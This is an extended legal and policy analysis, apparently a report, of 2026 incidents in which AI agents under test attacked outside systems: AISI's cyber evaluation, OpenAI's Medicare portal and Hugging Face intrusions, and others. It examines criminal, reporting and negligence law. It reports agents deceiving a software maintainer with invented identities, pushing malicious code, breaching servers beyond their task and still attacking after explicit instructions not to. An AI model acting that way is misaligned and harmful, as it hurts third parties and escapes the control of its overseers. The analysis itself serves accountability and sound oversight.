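Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search for them. Its discovery led Irregular to check its other clients' tests, so at least some of the later cases might have stayed hidden without that search. The search also exposed Anthropic to legal claims. Its July post listed precautions that could have helped, including checks on every route to the internet and live monitoring, and a claimant could copy much of that list into a complaint. The European Commission has since sent the company a request for information. A developer that never searches has no findings to report or explain publicly.

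This concern is real but easy to overstate, because the intrusion creates the liability whether or not the company reviews it. The records exist even if nobody reads them, and a court can order the company to produce them years later. Silence did not protect Meta or Google for long either, since journalists learned of their incidents and both companies then confirmed them.

Google had known about the intrusions since the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It reasoned that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it found that the companies were real. Google did contact those companies, which is the notice that matters most to a victim. But a developer cannot easily judge whether an intrusion was harmless, because only the victim knows what was on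 the system and who depended on it.

Existing law gives some protection to a company that investigates itself. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use safety improvements made after an incident to prove negligence, so it would be hard to use Anthropic's new rules for testers as proof that it was negligent. Many courts do not extend this protection to the findings of an investigation. A company can keep some findings confidential by having its lawyers direct the review, but that gives it a reason to publish less.

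Under a narrower protection, telling a victim about an intrusion would not count as an admission of fault. The victim could still sue over the intrusion, and the developer would have less reason to delay the warning. The EU's Code of Practice already takes this approach to serious incident reports, but those go to the authorities, not to the organisation whose systems the model entered.

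## The UK AI Security Institute's test: when a government body is the tester

According to its website, AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a government department was running the agents that targeted strangers in July 2026. No agent broke out of the test, because AISI had given every agent internet access. Based on the published facts, UK law probably did not make the test a crime or require anyone to report it.

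### What the agents did

AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It found that agents had gone beyond their task in ten of these runs, and it catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or more than a fifth.

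Most of the actions came from one agent trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, used invented identities to press one of them for approval, and sent people messages and files meant to make them or their AI coding tools run the code. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent briefly gained control inside the container but recovered nothing. Elsewhere, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it left behind.

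On the morning of 28 July, an alert about unusual outgoing traffic led AISI's staff to the malicious code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left on the site and notify the users they had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August.

AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

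### Would a clear instruction have stopped the attack?

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which suggested it believed they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how far this belief explained the attack. They restarted the agent in a simulation without internet access and edited its summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked after about four edits, the model usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

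A claimant could use that last result against AISI, which had not told its agents to leave real people alone. An explicit instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it stopped the simulated attack in 22 of 25 samples. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated agent also had 16 clues that the original one lacked. The instruction failed in the other three samples, so AISI could not have relied on it alone and also needed technical limits on what the agents could reach.

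The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A tester who repeats AISI's setup with another model will find it hard to argue that trouble was unforeseeable. AISI did this research itself, in cooperation with Anthropic, and is sharing the records with METR for independent review.

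### Rules that depend on an escape or on a developer

A law that required a report whenever a model escaped its test environment would have missed this incident, because AISI's sandbox successfully protected the rest of AISI's systems, as it was meant to. Whether a broader law would cover the incident depends on its wording, as California's vetoed SB 1047 shows. The bill's category for a critical failure of controls would not have fitted well, since AISI had chosen to allow the access. A second category, for a model that acts "other than at the request of a user", describes the agents' conduct much better, but the bill also required an increased risk of critical harm.

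That bill's reporting duty would not have applied to AISI anyway, and neither do those in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, because all three cover developers or providers. Anthropic probably had nothing to report under SB 53 either, because nobody was injured and the law's deception category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", while the agent was deceiving a software maintainer. Read literally, the category would also exclude a model that hid its conduct from AISI, because it would be deceiving the tester rather than the developer. That is an odd result for a law about models that evade oversight, since outside evaluators provide some of that oversight.

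The UK has no comparable statute. It relies on existing law and on regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains.

### The Computer Misuse Act offences

The UK's main hacking statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, applies to any "person", so it does not matter that AISI neither trained nor sold the models. It also covers someone who is in the UK when they cause an unauthorised act, even if the target computer is abroad. These are its main offences, as the official text stood in May 2024:

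| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a computer perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access | Intention to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2 | Committing a section 1 offence as a step towards a more serious crime | As for section 1, plus intention to commit or assist the further crime | 5 years |
| 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intention or recklessness about impairing a computer, program or data | 10 years |
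| 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes or seriously risks grave damage, for example to human life or the economy | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intention or recklessness about the damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for a section 1, 3 or 3ZA offence | Usually intention that someone will use it for the offence; for a supplier, believing this is likely is enough | 2 years |

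AISI could not use the attacks' failure as a defence. A person can commit the section 1 offence without gaining access, and section 3 requires recklessness about impairment but no actual impairment.

The Act also makes it easier to attribute an agent's conduct to its operator. In sections 3 and 3ZA, doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", which reasonably describes setting an AI agent to work. AISI gave the agents their task, tools and internet connection. It could argue that it only gave them an opportunity and did not cause what they did, but a court might not accept this when the agents were pursuing the task AISI had set.

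The case against AISI is much weaker on knowledge and intention. Under section 1, a person must intend to gain unauthorised access and know that it is unauthorised. AISI meant its agents to break into its own cyber range, and it could consent to that. A prosecutor might argue that a general intention to hack is enough, because a person need not have a particular computer in mind, but the intended access must still be unauthorised.

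Section 3 requires the person to know, at the time of the act, that it is unauthorised. Nothing published suggests that anyone at AISI knew what the agents were doing before the alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs soon afterwards. A tester who left the agents running after such an alert to see what they would do next would be in a far worse legal position.

Anthropic and OpenAI could face questions under section 3A because they let AISI use their models without the usual filters. But a supplier commits the section 3A offence only if it intends or believes that someone will use the tool to commit another offence under the Act. If no person had the knowledge those offences require, the agents' conduct was probably not an offence that the companies could have assisted.

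### Does open access make recklessness easier to argue?

In English criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. Recklessness is easier to argue against AISI than against OpenAI, because AISI had put no barrier between its agents and the public internet, while OpenAI can point to a barrier that it trusted and that failed because of an unknown flaw. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

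The timing weakens AISI's position, because the Hugging Face intrusion was already public when AISI's agents began targeting outsiders on 25 July. Two days earlier, the law firm Mishcon de Reya had warned in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organisation in a similar position might find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the consequences.

AISI's best answer is that it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to deceive strangers, which it had never seen a model do. It had also thought that models trained to behave well might not need an instruction to leave people alone. If a court accepted this, AISI would have been careless but not reckless, because it failed to recognise the risk of what then happened.

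Even if a prosecutor proved recklessness under section 3, a conviction would still require proof that someone at AISI knew the act was unauthorised, because the recklessness relates to impairment and not to authorisation. American law has much the same structure, since its reckless damage offence also requires intentional access.

### Is there a gap in the law?

Mishcon de Reya identified a "potential legislative gap" and asked whether Parliament should criminalise the negligent or reckless release of a system that can do this kind of damage. Its article, about OpenAI, discussed only section 1. The recklessness offences in sections 3 and 3ZA make the gap narrower than the article implies but do not close it. Suppose a company tests an agent that it knows might attack a hospital, and the agent shuts down the hospital's computers overnight. If nobody at the company knew about the attack until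 morning, the company probably committed no offence under the Act, however reckless the test was. Other crimes might apply if a patient died.

An offence limited to release or escape would not cover AISI's case, because AISI did not release a model and nothing escaped. A simpler change would be to amend section 3 to require only recklessness about authorisation, instead of knowledge. That could also criminalise security researchers who examine a system without being sure that the owner permits it.

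On 21 May, security minister Dan Jarvis pledged a statutory defence for researchers who act in good faith and "meet certain safeguards", according to Steelwise's *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*. Steelwise considers the proposed defence too narrow to protect many people. The defence would probably be of little use to AISI, which did not mean to examine anyone else's system.

An offence of negligence would go further and might discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Parliament could reduce that risk by limiting the offence to serious failures, such as running an agent with its filters off and no check on what it can reach. For less serious failures, a duty to report and a civil penalty would probably do more good than a prosecution.

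### What regulators and ministers have said

In early August, a UK regulator said it was monitoring developments but announced no action, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*, which did not name the regulator. AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the UK's voluntary system of testing models before release but did not rule out legislation (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)).

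On 22 September, the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI will help to write them, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

### Would a pending bill require a report?

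The government mentioned AI legislation in the 2024 King's Speech, but no bill had emerged by late August 2026, according to UK Human Rights Blog. The nearest proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would require providers of essential services, and some of the IT companies they depend on, to report significant incidents affecting their own systems. It does not regulate AI developers as such, and it focuses on the private sector.

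The bill would therefore probably not have required AISI to report, as the agents did not attack its own systems. A regulated company might have to report if someone else's agent broke into its network. As with breach-notification law, the duty would fall on the victim, who may know less about the intrusion than the tester.

A law on testing before release might not fill this gap either, because it could give AISI the right to demand models without regulating how AISI tests them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. If Parliament gives AISI the power to demand models, it would make sense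 to also require AISI to contain and monitor its tests and to report any harm or near miss to a separate body.

### The legal position of a government tester

Being a government body does not give AISI a general right to access other people's computers. Section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* protects conduct that other legislation authorises or requires. Intelligence agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with computers under separate legislation, but no known statute authorised AISI's agents to target GitHub's users.

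The department may also have protection under the long-standing rule that a statute binds the Crown, which includes central government, only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The Computer Misuse Act does not expressly bind the Crown, which would be a serious obstacle to prosecuting the department itself. The rule does not generally protect individual officials who commit crimes, so an employee who knowingly directed an unauthorised attack could still face a charge.

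Civil claims are more straightforward. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the government for wrongs committed by its employees and agents, although "agents" means people acting for the government, not software. A claimant would focus on what AISI's staff did, including the open connection, the faulty instructions and the lack of live monitoring. English courts generally apply the ordinary rules of negligence when a public body itself causes harm. The main difficulty would be proving a loss, because AISI found no real-world harm and courts do not usually award negligence damages for wasted time or annoyance.

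A government can also be liable for interfering with someone's property. UK Human Rights Blog cites *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), in which the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But the blog found no case in which an unintentional intrusion into a database counted as this kind of wrongful interference.

Data protection law may be the easiest to apply to AISI, because it expressly binds the Crown and does not require an intention to hack. An agent researched real maintainers to manipulate them, and the Information Commissioner's Office could ask what legal basis AISI had for using their personal information. AISI decided to run the agent and give it internet access, which could weaken any argument that it never decided to collect the information.

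Claimants outside the UK would find it harder to sue in their own courts, which generally give foreign governments immunity. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a spyware claim against Ethiopia because part of the alleged wrongdoing took place outside the United States. An American maintainer with a claim against AISI might therefore have a better chance suing in London.

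## The Australian Medicare portal: late notice and corporate responsibility

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website that the Australian government runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had identified the intrusion by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. No Australian law clearly required it to give notice sooner. Australia has an unusual rule that lets prosecutors prove a company's criminal intention from its corporate culture, but a prosecution on that basis would probably fail on the published facts.

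### What the agent did

OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. It broke in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States.

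The agent exploited a weakness in the public website and did not need a password. According to OpenAI's email, it read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, described the data as "aggregated medical statistics" and the impact as relatively minor. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but the government has consistently said it holds non-sensitive statistics.

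The agent also accessed three other systems in June, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Much less is publicly known about those incidents.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI was running the agent. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese says OpenAI's research team "used an internal model" to research medicine spending, which sounds like staff using a tool for their own work. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the events happened "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI's version is more likely, because its security team found the intrusion by reviewing training and evaluation runs. The research question may have been an exercise for the model.

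The difference could decide whether the EU's research exemption applies, since that exemption fits a training run better than everyday office work. It matters less in Australia, which has no AI statute with a similar exemption and whose criminal law applies at every stage of a model's development. It could still affect the evidence there, because an employee who set the task and followed the agent's progress would know far more than the operator of an automated run whose output nobody read.

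### From discovery to public announcement

The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the weakness is real |
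| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 to 20 September | The prime minister and his office learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident |

Just under 83 days passed between the intrusion and the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 because it combines an American date with an Australian one. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

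According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI held back its notice because it wanted to finish investigating and then describe the incident in full. The company now accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. Its explanation is understandable but does not fit the email very well, because the email was only five paragraphs long after four more weeks of investigation. An early warning would have been useful even without the details, because the portal still had the weakness that the agent had exploited.

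OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where members of the public send tips about flaws, which probably slowed the government's response. The message said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files, but a busy reader could still have taken it for a routine report from a researcher. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that both the delay and the method were unacceptable.

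The government also responded slowly. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia took 12 days to ask for more information. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to major cyber incidents, did not learn of the email for nine days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for this kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

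### Why OpenAI had no clear duty to tell Australia sooner

Australia has several laws that require organisations to report cyber incidents, but the main ones, like breach-notification laws elsewhere, place the duty on the victim.

Under the Privacy Act 1988, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected about a breach that is likely to cause serious harm. The agent apparently reached no personal information. Even if it had copied thousands of patient records, the duty to report would have belonged to Services Australia, which did not know the portal had been breached.

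The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires those responsible for critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents that affect their own assets, within 12 hours in the most serious cases and 72 hours in others. OpenAI was not responsible for the portal, and the Act generally excludes assets that Australia's national government owns.

The Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires certain businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours, but nobody demanded a ransom here. The Act also established a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents after they have happened, so it does not fill the gap in early warning.

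Foreign law would not have helped Australia much either. California's SB 53 did not clearly cover an intrusion that injured nobody, and a report under it would have gone to a Californian agency that had no duty to pass it on to another country. International law mostly imposes duties on states, not companies. OpenAI's notice therefore depended on its own policy, as far as the public record shows, and Australia had no deadline to enforce.

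### The computer offences

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001) added the main computer offences to Australia's Criminal Code. The offence that best fits the portal is in section 478.1. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists its elements:

- the person causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data
- the person intends to cause the access or modification
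- the person knows that it is unauthorised.

Restricted data is data protected by an access control system. The portal's published statistics would not qualify, but its internal program files and settings probably would. OpenAI might argue that a server whose files a stranger could read had no working access control. That argument would be weak, because the offence would have little effect if it excluded systems with flaws. The test file probably counts as a modification, since the Code's definition includes adding data.

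More serious offences fit the facts less well. Section 477.2 punishes an unauthorised modification if the person is reckless about whether it will impair data (Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment*), but a small test file is unlikely to impair anything. Section 477.1 requires an intention to commit or help with another serious offence (Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 477.1 Criminal Code Act 1995*), and nothing published suggests such an intention.

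OpenAI could not easily argue that the agent alone caused the access. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff supplied the model, the task and the internet connection. The US hacking statute has no equivalent provision, which makes it harder to link a developer to its agent's conduct under that law.

The offences also apply to conduct abroad if it has a result in Australia, and the agent read and created files on an Australian government system. A foreign defendant can have a defence if the country where it acted has no corresponding offence, but the United States has such an offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 62, 2021–22* describes a 2022 bill that would have amended the geographical rules, but the bill lapsed before that year's election.

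The main difficulty, as in the United States, is proving intention and knowledge. The laws are similar partly because both countries have joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which calls on its members to criminalise access without right "when committed intentionally". OpenAI has admitted that its models accessed the websites in ways "they were not authorised to", but it wrote this in September, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew and intended in June.

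### Proving fault through corporate culture

One way to convict OpenAI would be to show that an employee intended the agent to enter the portal and knew it had no permission. Nobody has published evidence of such an employee. According to Albanese, staff asked for research into public spending, and the agent looked for ways around the website's blocks. OpenAI says it did not know about the intrusion until August.

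Alternatively, Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code attributes intention or knowledge to a company that expressly or implicitly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. The prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Culture includes the attitudes, policies, rules and ordinary practices of the whole company or of the part where the events took place.

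This rule fits a large developer better than a search for one guilty employee does, because different teams design a model's training, set its tasks and monitor its activity, and each may know only part of what is happening. In the American investigations, OpenAI has argued that its knowledge of the warnings was scattered. That argument is less useful against a charge based on how the whole research operation worked.

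A prosecutor would start with the agent's lack of the usual public safeguards and with the warnings in May, when other agents got onto the internet without permission. If managers knew this and kept rewarding agents for finding an answer by any means, a court might conclude that they tolerated unauthorised access. The better-known warnings of 27 June and early July came after the Medicare intrusion on 18 June, so they are weak evidence of what the company tolerated at the time, and the late notice in September is even weaker evidence.

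OpenAI could reply that poor supervision does not amount to permission. The Code covers poor supervision in a separate rule, under which inadequate management or weak systems for passing on information can prove a company's negligence. That rule closely fits OpenAI's apparent failings, but it applies only to offences for which negligence is enough, and section 478.1 is not one of them.

The meaning of the culture rule is also unclear. On a narrow reading, a company can have permitted an offence only if a human committed it with the required intention, so OpenAI's culture permitted no offence if nobody there intended the access. On a broader reading, employees need only contribute to the access, and the company's culture is enough to establish the required intention. The text gives the broader reading some support, because the Code lists failure to maintain a culture of compliance as a separate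 way to prove authorisation. But that reading would also mean that a company could intentionally commit a crime that no human intended. Prosecutors have rarely used the rule, so the courts have given little guidance.

A conviction on the published facts would be unlikely under either reading, but the broader reading would give investigators a reason to examine OpenAI's training methods and internal messages. They would need evidence that the company was willing to accept break-ins in order to train capable agents. Most of that evidence is in the United States, so the police would probably need American help to obtain it.

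The maximum fine would be small. Section 478.1 carries up to two years in prison for an individual, which the standard formula converts to a fine of 600 penalty units for a company. At A$330 a unit in June 2026, this comes to A$198,000 per offence.

### The taskforce and the police

Albanese announced a taskforce on 24 September and said the government would urgently seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked the review to consider reporting duties and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was under review, was one of the agencies taking part.

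OpenAI told Kobie that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White (*OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

No police referral appears to have followed. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. The lack of charges may reflect the difficulty of proving intention, but the government could also have decided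 that the intrusion was too minor to justify the effort.

### The reforms announced in November

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Under the plans, which the Guardian reported and Bot Mutiny summarises, AI companies might have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
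- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The duties would apply "at every stage", so they would cover cases like this one whether the agent was in training, under evaluation or in internal use. The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models and investigating serious incidents (Information Age).

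The review's third recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. Unlike the laws in California and the EU, this wording does not depend on death, injury or any other listed harm, so it could easily cover the Medicare portal. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery, for example, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days the company took to notice the intrusion.

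A category as broad as misaligned behaviour could also produce too many reports, since it might include an agent that ignores a minor instruction and affects nobody outside the company. A workable law would need a threshold, perhaps any unauthorised access to an outsider's system. It would also need to name a recipient who can act on a report at once, since a quick email to the wrong inbox would repeat part of the problem.

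The fourth recommendation is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, including legal protection for those who make them. This protection would be modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts how the government can use information that organisations share about cyber incidents. It could persuade a developer to report an incident before it finishes investigating. It could also look like leniency towards companies that the government has promised to punish. To avoid this, the law could protect the contents of the report but leave regulators free to prove the underlying conduct with other evidence.

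The eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate offence of failure to prevent harm. A company would commit that offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

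Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery of foreign officials, and they can defend themselves by proving that they had adequate procedures. Under an AI version, prosecutors would ask whether OpenAI had limited what its agents could reach and acted on the warnings in May. This would avoid the hardest questions under section 478.1, which are whether any employee intended the access and whether a corporate culture can establish intention.

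The proposal still has gaps. "Harmful conduct" might not include reading program files and creating a test file, especially since Prime Minister Albanese called the direct implications minor. He did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. An offence limited to developers would not cover an outside tester who carelessly ran someone else's model. And unless the law allowed for a developer's lack of control, a developer could be prosecuted for what a customer's agent did after the customer removed its safeguards.

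Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objects that fines do not work on companies this rich and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The maximum fine under section 478.1 supports his point about fines, although Parliament could set a much higher one for a new offence. Personal liability would be a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors would again have to prove what a particular executive knew or failed to do. The failure-to-prevent offence, as the review describes it, applies only to the company.

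Australia would also have to enforce its rules against companies based mainly in the United States, where courts generally do not collect foreign criminal fines. The review recommends encouraging developers to bring research and training to Australia, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. It also recommends working with a local task force that OpenAI promised in its apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026)). Closer ties could give Australia earlier warnings and put more assets within reach of its courts, but they could also make the government reluctant to penalise a company whose information and investment it wants.

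## Who pays: negligence, strict liability and product liability

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Her death is probably the closest precedent for an AI system under test harming a stranger. Uber settled with her family within two weeks, and prosecutors charged only the employee in the driver's seat. Victims of an escaped agent would find it harder to get compensation, because most lose money and data, which negligence law protects less fully than life and health.

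### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

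The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing were further factors.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years' supervised probation. The family settled early on confidential terms, so no court decided whether Uber had been negligent, and later victims have no ruling from the case to cite.

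Uber's choices resemble those in the 2026 tests. It removed a protection that would have interfered with the test and relied instead on the driver, Vasquez, who failed to prevent the crash. But Vasquez's job was to watch the Tempe car, while OpenAI had nobody watching its agents' reasoning in July. There is therefore no obvious counterpart to Vasquez, and a claim would have to concern the company's own decisions.

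### Duty to a stranger

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, Zick (2026), a lawyer at Foley Hoag, suggests that negligence may fit the Hugging Face intrusion better than computer crime law, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Zick says that switching off the filters in a badly contained environment "begins to look like" a failure of reasonable care.

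The claim does not require a contract between OpenAI and Hugging Face. In most US states, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including damage to property, owes a duty of care to the people at risk, even strangers. A driver owes this duty to every pedestrian. California's Civil Code states a similar general rule, and the state's courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy.

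New York's courts put more weight on who the victim is. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the state's highest court limited the duty to people whom a careful person could have foreseen endangering. Hugging Face probably meets that test, since it hosts material an agent might search for answers. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had also already used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. The owners of the four accounts on other services are less foreseeable victims. A court might still include them, reasoning that an agent trying to break into one company will use whatever credentials it finds.

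### What counts as reasonable containment?

A developer does not have to guarantee that its test environment will hold. It has to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that delaying an evaluation to install live monitoring costs $100,000, and that an escape would cause a loss of $2 million that the monitoring would prevent. If the chance of an escape is 1 percent, the expected loss is $20,000 and the developer can reasonably go ahead. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $200,000 and the developer should wait. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but the calculation shows why early warnings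 matter so much. They raise P while the cost of the precaution stays the same.

OpenAI's findings would help a claimant show that worthwhile precautions were available. The company estimated that its later monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. In its first statement in July, quoted by KQED, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to strengthen "cyber protections during evaluation time and monitoring during internal testing". *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company has since promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. A claimant generally could not use those later improvements to prove carelessness, but could use them to show that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied that it was.

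OpenAI's best defence is that it took precautions and the agents got past them through a flaw nobody knew about. A court would not expect a company to patch an unknown flaw, but it might well expect a second safeguard, because a hacking evaluation is supposed to find unknown flaws.

A court could find a developer negligent even if its competitors ran tests in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may have been slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

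### Foreseeability before and after July 2026

The claimant must show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the precise way it happened. Here, they would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted its agents would go through a Modal customer's application to reach Hugging Face. It is enough if a reasonable developer would have expected agents loose on the internet to break into somebody's systems.

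Courts judge this by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so the answer varies between incidents that look similar.

| Incident | What the tester could already have known |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's intrusions, from January | Models could hack, but no developer had disclosed a comparable attack on outsiders |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet without permission in May |
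| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Agents in the same evaluation had also taken control of an internal service |
| AISI and the software maintainer, from 25 July | The Hugging Face intrusion was public |

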